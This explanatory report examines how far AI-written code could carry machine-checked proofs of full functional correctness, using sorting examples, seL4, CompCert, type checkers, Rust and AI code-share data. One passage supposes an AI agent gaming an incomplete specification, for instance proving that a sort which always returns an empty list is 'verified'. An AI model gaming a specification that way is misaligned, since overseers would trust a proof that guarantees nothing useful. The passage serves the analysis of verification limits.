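# How much AI-written software could carry full formal functional specifications

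## What does it mean for software to carry a full formal specification?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program behaves as intended. It requires a formal specification, which states in a mathematical language what the program must do, and a machine-checkable proof that the program meets this specification on every possible input. Testing, by contrast, checks the program's results on only some inputs.

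In the late 1960s, Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare worked out the basic method for proving that a program meets its specification. Researchers have since applied it to a few substantial systems, including the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert C compiler, but almost no production software carries such a proof. Kleppmann (2025) noted in *Prediction* that industrial engineers rarely used formal methods, even for medical devices and aircraft, because the proofs took doctoral-level training and a lot of labour. AI agents now write a large share of new code and can also write proofs, which reopens the question of how much software could carry one.

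A full specification covers all of a program's intended input-output behaviour, and a proof that the program meets it establishes full functional correctness. Many proofs establish only a partial property, such as "never crashes", which leaves most of the behaviour unspecified. The difference is easy to underestimate, even for a very small program.

### A sorting function, specified twice

Take a function `sort` that receives a list of integers *a* and returns a list *b*. An obvious requirement is that the output is in order:

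```
Sorted(b):   for all i, j with 0 ≤ i < j < |b|,   b[i] ≤ b[j]
```

Here |b| is the length of the list and b[i] is the item at position i, counting from zero. A function that ignores its input and returns the empty list satisfies this specification, since an empty list has no two items out of order. So does a function that always returns 1, 2, 3. A specification is vacuous if it is so weak that wrong programs also satisfy it.

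People make this mistake in print. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how developers can specify what they want from AI-written code, includes a sample test that feeds random lists to a sorting function and checks only that each item is no larger than the next. The function that always returns an empty list would pass this test, but it would fail the two worked examples beside it, which the essay presents as the weaker kind of check.

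The missing requirement is that the output is a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same items, each the same number of times:

```
Perm(a, b):   for all x,   count(x, a) = count(x, b)

Full specification:   for all a,   Sorted(sort(a)) and Perm(a, sort(a))
```

For any list of integers, exactly one output meets both requirements. But if the function sorts customer records by surname, two customers called Jones can come out in either order. If callers rely on ties keeping their original order, the specification needs another clause to require it. The specification also sets no limits on time or memory, so a sort too slow to be usable would still meet it.

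Sorted and Perm together form the function's postcondition, which must hold when the function returns. A precondition is what the caller must guarantee beforehand. Sorting integers needs no precondition, but sorting floating-point numbers needs one because they include a "not a number" value for which every order comparison is false. If the caller breaks the precondition, the proof guarantees nothing about the result.

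*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, an essay from the developers of the proof tool Lean, gives a theorem of this form about a version of the compression library zlib that an AI agent wrote in Lean. For any data smaller than 2³⁰ bytes, compressing and then decompressing it returns the original. The size limit is the precondition. The essay attributes the limit to how the agent built the proof; the compression method itself doesn't need it.

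### How a loop invariant carries the proof

Selection sort is one of the simplest ways to sort a list. It repeatedly finds the smallest item that remains and moves it to the front of the unsorted part:

```
b := a;   n := |a|
for k = 0, 1, ..., n − 1:
    m := position of a smallest item among b[k], ..., b[n − 1]
    swap b[k] and b[m]
return b
```

There are infinitely many lists, so nobody can establish the specification by trying them all. The proof rests instead on a loop invariant, a statement that holds every time the program comes round to the same point in the loop. At the start of round k, this one works:

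- b is a permutation of a;
- the first k items of b are in order;
- none of the first k items is larger than any of the items after them.

The program meets its specification if a handful of logical statements are true. Each is a proof obligation.

*The invariant holds at the start.* When k = 0, b is a copy of a, and there are no "first k items" to be out of order.

*Each round preserves the invariant.* Suppose the invariant holds at the start of round k. Swapping two items doesn't change how often each value appears, so b is still a permutation of a. The item moved into position k came from the unsorted part, so by the third clause it is at least as large as everything before it, and the first k + 1 items are in order. It was also the smallest item left, so nothing after it is smaller. So the invariant holds at the start of round k + 1.

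*The invariant implies the postcondition when k reaches n.* The "first k items" are then the whole list, so the list is in order, and it is a permutation of the input.

*The loop stops.* The counter k goes up by one each round and the loop ends at n.

This is ordinary mathematical induction. The third clause of the invariant isn't in the specification, but the middle step needs it to guarantee that the next item belongs after the earlier ones. Much of the ingenuity in program proofs goes into finding clauses like that. A real programming language adds more routine obligations, such as proving that every position lies inside the list and that no counter overflows.

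### Who checks the proof, and what remains on trust

Mistakes in a proof on paper can go unnoticed, so verification uses software to check proofs. In a proof assistant such as Rocq, Isabelle or Lean, a person or an AI writes the proof, with some automated help, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step. The Lean essay says a suitable kernel is a few thousand lines long, short enough for people to audit completely, and recommends independent versions in other languages as a cross-check.

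With an automated verifier such as Dafny, Verus or SPARK, the programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and invariants next to the code. The tool turns them into proof obligations and passes these to a logic solver, which tries to prove them without help. This takes far less writing when the solver succeeds. When it fails, the programmer may learn little more than that it failed. The Lean developers also complain that such proofs can break when the solver changes, though they are comparing a rival approach with their own.

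Either way, the proof relies on a trusted base, which is everything it assumes without proving. This includes the kernel, the mathematical model of the programming language, and usually the compiler and the processor. With an automated verifier, it normally also includes the solver, which is a much bigger program than a kernel. The trusted base also includes the assumption that the specification fits its purpose, since no proof can show that Sorted and Perm are what the user wanted.

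### Why no tool can settle every program

No tool can correctly determine, for every program and every specification, whether the program meets the specification. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If a property concerns what programs compute (as opposed to how their text looks), and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

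For example, no tool can always decide correctly whether a program sorts. Suppose such a tool, D, existed. For any program P and input x, we could build a program Q that takes a list, runs P on x, ignores the result, and then sorts the list. Q sorts correctly if P eventually stops on x, but never returns anything if P runs forever. Running D on Q would therefore reveal whether P stops on x. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve this problem, known as the halting problem, so D cannot exist.

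The theorem is about a single procedure that must answer for all programs. It did nothing to prevent the proof about selection sort above. A tool escapes it as soon as it may reply "don't know" or run out of time, and real verifiers do both. Checking a finished proof is also untouched, because each step either follows one of the rules or doesn't. And engineers don't pick programs at random: they usually have some reason in mind why a program works, and an invariant is that reason written down. (For any sound proof system there are correct programs whose correctness it cannot prove, but they are unlikely to turn up in a braking controller.)

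In practice, the theorem means that a person or an AI often has to supply the invariants and the key steps of the proof.

### Checking code without trusting its author

This is why code has become the standard example of an AI output that people can check without trusting the AI. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) describes a process in which a human writes the specification, an AI writes both the program and the proof, and a checker decides whether the proof is valid. Tegmark compares the proof to a needle in a haystack, hard to find but easy to recognise, and puts the checker at 300 lines of Python. Kleppmann argues that it doesn't matter if the model hallucinates, because the checker rejects the bad proof and the agent has to try again. No comparable checker exists for a medical opinion or a policy memo, so the reader has to judge the content or trust the source.

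The argument holds even for an AI that is trying to deceive its users, provided the kernel has no flaw to exploit. But the checker checks only what the specification covers. The Lean essay asserts that "a proof cannot be gamed", which is true of the proof but too strong for the whole system, because an incomplete specification can be gamed. An agent told to produce a verified sort, with Sorted as the only requirement, could write a function that always returns the empty list and give a valid proof that it meets the specification.

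The zlib theorem has a similar gap. Taken alone, it would hold even if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged. Another of the essay's examples is a cryptographic library whose running time varies slightly with the secret key, which lets an attacker recover the key by timing it. Tests miss this, and so would a proof of the library's full input-output behaviour, unless the specification also covered timing.

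So the work shifts to writing the specification, and people disagree about how hard that is. Kleppmann considers it vastly easier than writing the proof by hand. The Lean developers find it easier than writing an optimised implementation, and suggest using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that for a messy real-world application, the specification is often longer and harder to write than the application. These claims are compatible, since they compare specifications with different things and have different software in mind. A specification for sorting takes two lines, while one for a payroll system would be longer.

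### How much new code AI writes

Nobody has directly measured AI's share of all new code. The broadest count comes from the code-hosting site GitHub, where more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) in September 2026 began as an AI agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The figure counts changes rather than lines. It is also a minimum because it includes only the agents that GitHub could detect, as Rojas (2026) points out in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*.

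Outside counts find a smaller share of pull requests involving agents than GitHub reports. Amplifying (2026), which publishes an index of coding agents, sampled 1,990 recent public pull requests around the start of December and found a visible agent mark on 17.8%. GitHub's figures generally include private repositories, which may explain some of the gap. AI World (2026) mapped a million critical open-source repositories and found an even lower share, with agents co-authoring 10% of pull requests in May 2026, up from 2% the previous October. That 10% is probably out of date, given how fast GitHub's own number rose over the summer.

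In surveys, developers report that AI writes about half of their code. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professionals between May and July. On average, they reported that agents had fully written about 47% of their previous month's code. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) put the figure at 51.9% across more than 400 companies in the second quarter, up from 27.4% the quarter before. Both figures are self-reported, and DX interprets its own as an estimate of how much work developers delegate, not a literal measure of output.

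Technology companies report higher numbers for their own code. Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) warns against averaging company figures with survey results, since the populations and definitions differ.

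"Around half of new professional code" is roughly right for mid-2026, with two qualifications that matter for dangerous software. Developers who work mainly in C and C++, the languages of most operating systems and many embedded devices, told JetBrains that they still write 38% of their code entirely by hand, compared with 27% for developers overall. All these figures also describe only new code, and much of the software that runs banks and power stations is decades old.

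*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that after firms adopted coding agents, human review took longer and more changes needed revision, so part of the productivity gain never reached the finished software. A machine-checked proof could replace some of this review, though somebody would still have to read the specification.

### Which software, and a fraction of what

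The case for proof is strongest for high-stakes software, meaning software whose failure or compromise could kill people, disable essential services or cause very large losses. Flight controls, insulin pumps and payment settlement qualify. Many components that nobody thinks of as safety equipment also qualify, because attackers can do great damage through them. For example, the Heartbleed bug went undetected through two years of code review in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and exposed the private communications of millions of people.

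For such software the useful target is often proof-level assurance, meaning a machine-checked proof of the most important properties, whether or not those properties cover everything the software should do. But an estimate of the fraction of high-stakes software that could reach this target means little unless it is clear what the fraction counts. For example, a hypothetical infusion pump has 200,000 lines of code in 20 components. Its makers prove the key properties of two components, the dose controller and the module that screens incoming commands, which together have 8,000 lines. They have covered 4% of the pump's software by lines of code and 10% by components.

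Counting by expected harm gives a third answer. Let hᵢ be the harm to expect each year from faults in component i, which is the probability of each failure times its severity, added up. Let rᵢ be the share of that harm which the proved properties rule out, or zero where there is no proof. The covered fraction is then

```
F = (sum of rᵢ · hᵢ) / (sum of hᵢ)
```

If the two proved components account for 70% of the pump's expected harm, and the proofs rule out 80% of the harm in each, F is 56%.

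Each count has a weakness. Lines are easy to count, but counting them gives more weight to verbose code, and AI tends to be verbose. DX found that the median pull request grew from 44 to 72 lines in the year to June 2026. If the extra lines are in unproved code, the proved share shrinks even though the risk may not have changed. A count of components depends on where engineers happened to draw the boundaries. Expected harm is closest to what a hospital or a regulator wants to know, but calculating it requires probabilities for rare failures, and nobody has good estimates of those for most systems.

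## What did seL4 and CompCert prove, and at what cost?

The two best-known proofs of full functional correctness date from the 2000s. A team at the Australian research institute NICTA proved seL4, an operating-system kernel, correct, and Xavier Leroy of the French institute Inria led the proof of CompCert, a C compiler. A fault in a kernel can corrupt every program running on it, and a faulty compiler can introduce a bug when it compiles correct source code. People wrote both proofs before AI could help, so they provide a baseline for how much human labour this kind of assurance takes.

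### Three descriptions of one kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware. seL4 is a microkernel, so it does only a few jobs, such as switching between threads, passing messages between them, mapping memory and checking access rights. File systems, networking and device drivers run as ordinary programs. A thread can use an object only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies the object and the operations allowed on it. In 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines, according to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*.

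*seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) describes the kernel at three levels of detail and proves that each level agrees with the one above it.

*The abstract specification* takes 4,900 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. It describes what each system call does, down to how programs encode their requests in binary, but not how the kernel does it. It allows several outcomes where the designers wanted to leave a choice open. For example, its scheduler may run any thread that is ready.

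*The executable specification* defines the algorithms and data structures, such as the scheduler's queue of threads for each priority. The team wrote it as a 5,700-line prototype in the programming language Haskell, ran real programs against it on a simulated processor, and translated it automatically into 13,000 lines of Isabelle.

*The C code* is a manual rewrite for speed. It comes to 15,000 lines once a tool has imported it into Isabelle. Each queue is now a linked list, with each thread's record pointing to the next. The team defined a precise mathematical meaning for a large subset of C and used only that subset, which excludes `goto` and calls through function pointers.

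### What the theorem states

Refinement joins the levels: everything that the more concrete description does, the more abstract one allows. Treat each description as a machine that moves from state to state. The concrete machine C refines the abstract machine A if there is a relation R between their states such that:

```
1.  for every starting state s of C,
    A has a starting state σ with R(σ, s)

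2.  if R(σ, s) holds and C can step from s to s′,
    then A can step from σ to some σ′ with R(σ′, s′)
```

By induction, A could have done anything that C can do over a run of any length. Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and that the C code refines the executable specification. Because refinement is transitive, the C code also refines the abstract specification, which is the main theorem.

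Suppose the C code takes thread 7 off the front of a linked list and switches to it. The relation R requires the list in memory to hold the same threads, in the same order, as the queue in the executable specification, so that specification also picks thread 7. The abstract specification allows this choice only if thread 7 is ready to run, so the proof must show that it is, using either a check the code has just made or an invariant.

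Proving facts of this kind, or invariants, took 80% of the effort in the step from the abstract to the executable specification. Matching up the two descriptions took the other 20%. The team proved more than 150 invariants. One is that if anyone holds a capability to reply to a thread, that thread must be waiting for a reply. Another is that if one object refers to another, a path leads back, so that the kernel can clean up every reference before it deletes anything. The team had to show that every kernel operation preserves each invariant, even if the two are unrelated.

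The model lets user programs do anything to the memory they can reach, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. The theorem implies that no program can crash the kernel with a malformed request, that the kernel never follows a null pointer, and that every system call finishes. These guarantees depend on the proof's assumptions, some of which later turned out to be false.

### Security properties and the compiled binary

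Once the C code refines the abstract specification, many other properties need a proof only at the abstract level. One is integrity, which means that no thread can change data without the authority to do so. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that proving integrity this way took 7.4 person-months, and they estimate that a direct proof about the C code would have taken at least ten times as long.

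Confidentiality was harder because refinement doesn't preserve secrecy. Take a specification that allows a program to set a public variable v1 to either 0 or 1. This code refines it:

```
if (v2) v1 = 0; else v1 = 1;
```

If v2 is another program's secret, the code leaks it, even though the specification allows each outcome. The team had to remove every such visible choice from the abstract specification and repair the existing proofs, which took 18.5 person-months. They also replaced the scheduler, because its decisions could carry information between programs. The final theorem applies to any two system states that look the same to a program P, and to whatever is running if it has permission to send data to P, but that may differ everywhere else. After one more step, the two states must still look the same to P.

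The 2009 proof went only as far as the C source and assumed the compiler was correct. A later toolchain translates the machine code produced by the compiler GCC back into logic, using a formal model of the Arm instruction set. It then uses logic solvers to prove, function by function, that the machine code refines the C. By 2014 this worked for every function in the original proof at GCC's lower optimisation setting, and for 214 of 266 functions at the higher setting that the kernel normally used. Heiser reports that the toolchain now connects to formal models of Arm and RISC-V, an open processor design.

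### What seL4 cost

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Kernel design, Haskell prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Setting up the two specifications in Isabelle | 0.6 |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8 |
| Proof from executable specification to C | 3 |
| Later: integrity and confidentiality | 4 |
| Later: compiled binary | 2 |

The correctness proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 lines for every line of C. Only 11 of those person-years went into seL4 itself, since other projects can reuse the tools. Klein and colleagues expected a similar new kernel to need 6 person-years of proof and 2 of development. They put the cost of seL4 and its correctness proof at $362 per line of code, against an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 for a demanding security certification that requires much weaker evidence. (The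 2009 paper gave the rule of thumb as $10,000, which they later called an embarrassing typo.)

The work needed to re-verify a change depends much more on how many invariants it disturbs than on its length. Local optimisations took little work to re-verify, and a new system call that bundled existing ones took less than a week of proof work, according to the 2009 account. But a new kind of single-use reply capability, which changed less than 5% of the code, broke assumptions throughout the kernel and took about a person-year to re-verify. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took a few months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to re-verify.

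Heiser states that proof effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. Doubling the specification would then quadruple the effort, unless the designers could split the program into parts with narrow interfaces. Kernels are hard to split because their functions depend heavily on one another. The proof base has grown to well over a million lines since 2009, while the kernel still has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. Much of that growth covers additional processors and properties, but it still suggests that the first 20 person-years understate the total effort.

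### Which versions of seL4 have a proof

"Verified seL4" means particular configurations of the kernel on particular processors. The list below combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with two proofs completed this year by Proofcraft (2026), the company that does much of the verification. The "fast path" is hand-optimised code for handling the most common kind of message, and MCS is a version of the kernel that can guarantee processor time to critical tasks.

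| Configuration | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | C code with fast path, integrity, confidentiality, binary |
| 32-bit Arm as a hypervisor | C code with fast path |
| 64-bit Arm | C code with fast path, integrity, confidentiality (August 2026) |
| 64-bit RISC-V | C code, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V with MCS | C code (June 2026) |
| 64-bit x86 | C code without fast path |

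All of these run on a single processor core. Proofcraft is working on a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core. None of the proofs covers the kernel's boot code or the hardware unit that controls which memory a device can reach.

### Proving a compiler pass by pass

CompCert translates a large subset of C into machine instructions. Its specification is easier to state than a kernel's, because a compiler has one main duty, which is to leave the meaning of the program alone. The observable behaviour of a program is the sequence of its inputs and outputs, together with whether it stops, runs forever or "goes wrong" by doing something that C leaves undefined, such as reading beyond the end of an array. The semantic preservation theorem is:

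```
For every source program S and compiled program T:
if the compiler turns S into T without reporting an error,
and S never goes wrong,
then every observable behaviour of T is an allowed behaviour of S.
```

CompCert's theorem has the same form as seL4's, with the compiled program as the concrete machine and the source program as the abstract one. Two of its conditions matter in practice: compilation must succeed, and the source program must have no undefined behaviour. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so only use and testing can show that CompCert compiles anything. Even a trivial case of undefined behaviour in the source program removes the guarantee.

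Leroy (2009), in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler*, describes a chain of 14 passes through 8 intermediate languages, each pass with its own proof. One pass, constant propagation, replaces calculations whose result the compiler can work out in advance:

```
source              target
y := 5              y := 5
x := y + 1          x := 6
print x             print x
```

The proof is a simulation. It defines a source state and a target state as matching when both programs are at the same point, all variables and memory agree, and every result of the compiler's analysis (here, that y is 5 after the first line) is true. For each kind of instruction, it then shows that if the states match and the source takes a step, the target can take a step that produces the same output and leaves the states matching. At the middle line, the analysis gives 5 as the value of y. Because the states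 match, this is true, so the source sets x to 6. The target also sets x to 6, and the states still match. A separate lemma shows that the analysis's results are always true.

Some compiler passes delete instructions, so the source program can take a step while the target program takes none. If this were allowed without limit, a compiler could delete an endless loop, and every step of the source would still count as matching a target that had already finished. The proof rules this out with a number that decreases each time the source steps without the target and can't decrease forever.

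The simulation runs from source to target, whereas the theorem needs the opposite direction. The gap closes because the target language is deterministic. If the source has a behaviour B, the simulation shows that the target has B too, and the target has only one behaviour, so whatever it does is something the source could do. (The two projects use "forward simulation" for opposite directions, which makes their papers confusing to read side by side.)

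Leroy left some of CompCert's algorithms unproved. To assign variables to processor registers, CompCert uses an unproved heuristic and then runs a proved checker on the result. If the assignment is wrong, the checker rejects it and compilation fails. A proof kernel checks proofs from an untrusted author in the same way.

In 2009 CompCert had 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq) and had taken about three person-years. The compiler's algorithms made up 14% of those lines, the definitions of the languages 10%, and the proofs 76%, so each line of compiler needed between five and six lines of proof. seL4 needed about four times as many per line of code, probably partly because Leroy wrote CompCert in Coq as mathematical functions and had no C code full of pointers to connect to them. Programs compiled with CompCert ran about 12% slower than those compiled with GCC at its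 usual optimisation setting.

The early CompCert proof started from Clight, a smaller language than C, so it didn't cover parsing, type checking or the simplification of full C into Clight. It also didn't cover printing the instructions as text, or the assembler and linker that turn the text into an executable file.

### Did the proofs keep bugs out?

The seL4 proof exposed many bugs that testing had missed. Student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its proof began in earnest, and the proof exposed another 144. None was a flaw in an algorithm, because the step from abstract to executable specification had already exposed those. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or forgotten updates, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. For example, the code tested for zero to see whether an interrupt was pending,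 but the Arm interrupt controller uses 255 to mean none.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports the best independent test of CompCert. The team's tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour and print a checksum of their variables at the end, so all correct compilers must produce the same output. The team compiled each program with several compilers at several optimisation settings and treated any disagreement as evidence of a bug, usually in the compiler whose output differed from the majority. Over three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without warning.

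CompCert was no exception at first. Csmith found six cases in which it produced wrong code, all in the unproved front end. One involved this function:

```
int bar(unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }
```

The right answer is always 1, because C compares the two sides as signed numbers, but the code CompCert generated returned 0. Two further bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which set no limit on a number that has to fit in 16 bits, so CompCert could emit an instruction that doesn't exist. The assembler rejected it. Leroy then extended the proof to cover C's implicit conversions between number types. After that, the team spent about six years of processor time testing the development version and found no wrong code.

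Csmith's random tests found many bugs in the middle stages of other compilers, where they optimise code, but none in the corresponding proved stages of CompCert. The proof is probably the main reason, although CompCert also attempts fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM and so has fewer places for bugs to occur. Random testing can't show that no bugs remain.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that spread data across several computers and came with machine-checked proofs. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers. They found none in the distributed protocols, which are notoriously error-prone and were the main subject of the proofs. Eleven were in the thin layer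 of unproved code that connects each system to the network and the disk, three were in specifications and two were in verification tools. For instance, Chapar's proof assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but real networks sometimes do, and a duplicate could make the stored data inconsistent. In IronFleet, an interrupted verification run could report that an incorrect program had passed.

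So most of the bugs were where verified code met something the proof only assumed. seL4's recent bugs fit this pattern. Security fixes in its 2024 and 2025 releases dealt with crashes in unverified configurations. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a critical crash bug that also affected verified 32-bit Arm configurations and had been present in every earlier version. A program with enough memory privileges could ask the kernel to perform cache maintenance on a page that was no longer mapped. The processor then raised a fault inside the kernel, which crashed the whole system. The theorem that the kernel can't crash was still valid, but it relied on the false assumption that cache operations were correct.

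For the following release, developers audited the code that the proofs don't cover, and the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic in *seL4 News* for reporting a number of the problems. Proof work also continues to uncover bugs, including several of the faults fixed in release 16.0.0, which were found during work on the MCS version.

### What the theorems still leave on trust

*Hardware.* The seL4 proofs assume that the processor follows its manual. Formal instruction-set models make that assumption precise, and engineers have checked them extensively against real chips, but no proof connects them to the circuits of the processors people use. A chip can fail if it overheats, and an attacker can sometimes flip bits in memory by reading neighbouring cells very rapidly, a technique called Rowhammer. Heiser notes that the proofs' guarantees no longer hold in such cases.

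*Assembly and boot code.* In the 2009 version, the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. The other 1,200 lines, which start up the kernel, remain outside the proof, as does the handwritten assembly, including the part that saves one thread's registers and loads another's. Release 16.0.0 also fixed a bug there, which let one register carry over between threads on verified Arm configurations. The obstacle to verifying this code seems to be effort more than feasibility. Other researchers had verified context-switching code before the seL4 proof was finished, and the seL4 team had verified the design of an earlier version of the boot code.

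For the configurations it covers, seL4's binary proof removes the need to trust GCC, but requires trusting the translation toolchain and two logic solvers instead. Compiling seL4 with CompCert would not let the two theorems be combined, because kernel code deliberately breaks some of C's rules and CompCert guarantees nothing for programs that do. The binary proof can handle such code because it can use facts about memory that the seL4 proof has already established.

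Later work also closed some of CompCert's gaps. *Validating LR(1) Parsers* (Jourdan, Pottier and Leroy, 2012) added a verified parser, and a commercial tool now compares the finished executable with the instructions CompCert generated. Users still have to trust the translation of the compiler from Coq to OCaml, and the OCaml compiler that builds it. The standard theorem also assumes that a program never runs out of stack space, though real programs sometimes do.

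The proof checker is part of the trusted base, and its record is good but not perfect. Isabelle can export its proofs so that a separate checker can confirm what its kernel accepted. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020) reports that developers had found about one critical bug a year in Coq's kernel. In response, Sozeau and colleagues used Coq to prove a checker for most of its logic correct. They had to assume that the logic is consistent, because no logic this strong can prove its own consistency.

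*The specification.* The integrity and confidentiality proofs reduce the risk that seL4's abstract specification itself permits something harmful, but they don't remove it.

### Side channels

A side channel leaks information through something the specification doesn't describe, such as running time, power use or the state of a cache. seL4's confidentiality theorem covers the information programs can get from memory and registers. It guarantees very little about timing, because none of the models behind it include time.

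In a typical cache attack, a spy program fills the processor's cache (a small, fast store for recently used data) with its own data. The victim program then runs, and its secret determines which memory it reads and therefore which of the spy's entries it pushes out. When the spy runs again, it times its reads of the same data. The slow reads show which entries are gone, and from these the spy can infer part of the secret. This leak doesn't violate the theorem, because the victim never wrote to any memory that the spy can read.

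seL4's developers are trying to close such channels with "time protection", in which the kernel clears or divides up shared hardware state whenever it switches between programs that must stay apart. Sison (2026) describes continuing work to prove in Isabelle that seL4 enforces this, provided that the processor offers suitable operations for clearing its state. Many processors don't. The proof is meant to reach down to the C code, and early attempts kept breaking the existing correctness proofs. Sison reports that a new approach has removed the main cause of those breakages.

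Compilers can cause a related problem when they optimise "constant-time" code, which cryptographers write so that secrets never affect which branch the program takes or which address it reads. Optimisation can make branches or addresses depend on secrets without changing any input or output, so semantic preservation allows it. *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler* (Barthe, Blazy and colleagues, 2020) proves that a slightly modified CompCert keeps constant-time code constant-time. The proof covers branches and memory addresses but not time, so it also assumes that the processor's basic instructions take equally long whatever data they handle, which isn't true of multiplication and division on some chips.

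## How much do type checking and testing catch?

Most developers rely on type checkers and tests, which take much less work than proofs like seL4's or CompCert's. A proof is therefore worth the extra work only if it rules out faults that these methods would have missed.

### What a type checker proves

A type states what kind of value something is, such as a number, a piece of text or a list of integers. A type checker reads a program without running it and rejects it if some operation could receive the wrong kind of value. This amounts to a small proof about every possible run, and the programmer only has to write down some of the types. But the property is weak. The type of `sort` says that it takes a list of integers and returns a list of integers, and the faulty version that always returns the empty list has the same type. (In Lean and Rocq, a type can express the whole specification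 of sorting, but then somebody has to supply the proof.)

JavaScript, the main language of web pages, does no such checking. If a function meant to add numbers is given 3 and the text "0", it returns the text "30". Gao, Bird and Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*, measured how many real bugs a type checker would have caught. They drew 400 fixed bugs at random from public projects on GitHub and went back to the code just before each fix. They added types to the part the fix had changed and ran two checkers, Microsoft's TypeScript and Facebook's Flow. Each reported an error on 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.5% to 18.5%. In 78% of the bugs that neither checker detected, the programmer had used values of the right type but implemented the specification wrongly.

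The 15% probably understates the benefit, because it counts only bugs that had already got through whatever testing and review the projects did. A type checker also catches many mistakes within seconds of the programmer making them. Stricter checking helps too, since 22 of the 60 bugs that TypeScript detected could be found only after version 2.0 began tracking which values might be missing. But TypeScript deliberately leaves loopholes to work with untyped JavaScript, so a program that passes can still contain type errors.

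Comparisons of whole projects are less encouraging. *To Type or Not to Type* (2022), a different study with the same title as Gao and colleagues' paper, found that bug fixes made up 20.6% of changes in the average TypeScript project, against 12.6% in the average JavaScript project. Types are unlikely to be the cause. Teams that choose TypeScript may build more complicated applications or label their fixes more carefully. Gao and colleagues avoided these differences between teams by checking the same code with and without types.

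### What Rust's ownership rules add

In C and C++, a program can pass the type checker and still write past the end of an array or use memory that it has already released. Attackers can sometimes use these memory-safety bugs to take over the program. Rust prevents most of them with extra rules that its compiler enforces. Each value has one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code may borrow the value, but the borrowing must end before the program frees it. At any moment, either many borrowers can read the value or a single borrower can change it.

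```
let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
let first = &v[0];        // borrows the first item
v.push(4);                // rejected by the compiler
println!("{}", first);
```

If the list has no room for a fourth item, the program would copy the list elsewhere and free the old memory, leaving `first` pointing at freed memory. A C++ compiler accepts the equivalent program.

These rules don't make a program correct, or even free of run-time errors. Rust usually checks array positions while the program runs, so a bad position stops the program instead of corrupting memory. In a braking controller, stopping could still be a disaster. Programmers can also mark a block of code as `unsafe`, which lets them do some things the compiler can't check.

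The best evidence on Rust's effect comes from Android, where Google has written much of its new low-level code in Rust. Memory-safety vulnerabilities there fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). In 2025 they made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70% (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025). By then, Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for its C and C++ code.

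A rate based on one bug is uncertain, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval, about 1.1 bugs per million lines, is some 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. A bigger doubt is that people have had many more years to find bugs in the older code. The one Rust bug was a buffer overflow in `unsafe` code, which makes up about 4% of Android's Rust. Google fixed it before release, and Android's memory allocator would have turned it into a crash anyway.

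Google's developers also spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes of similar size, and had to undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often. These figures leave out the effort of learning Rust, but they suggest that this kind of guarantee can save at least as much work as it adds. It doesn't help with the other 80% of Android's vulnerabilities, which can include missing permission checks.

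### Testing with chosen and random inputs

A unit test runs code on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, for example checking that sorting 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3. AI has made unit tests very easy to produce, and writing them was one of the first tasks that Congdon, a software engineer, felt comfortable delegating. Unit tests miss bugs triggered only by inputs that nobody thought to try.

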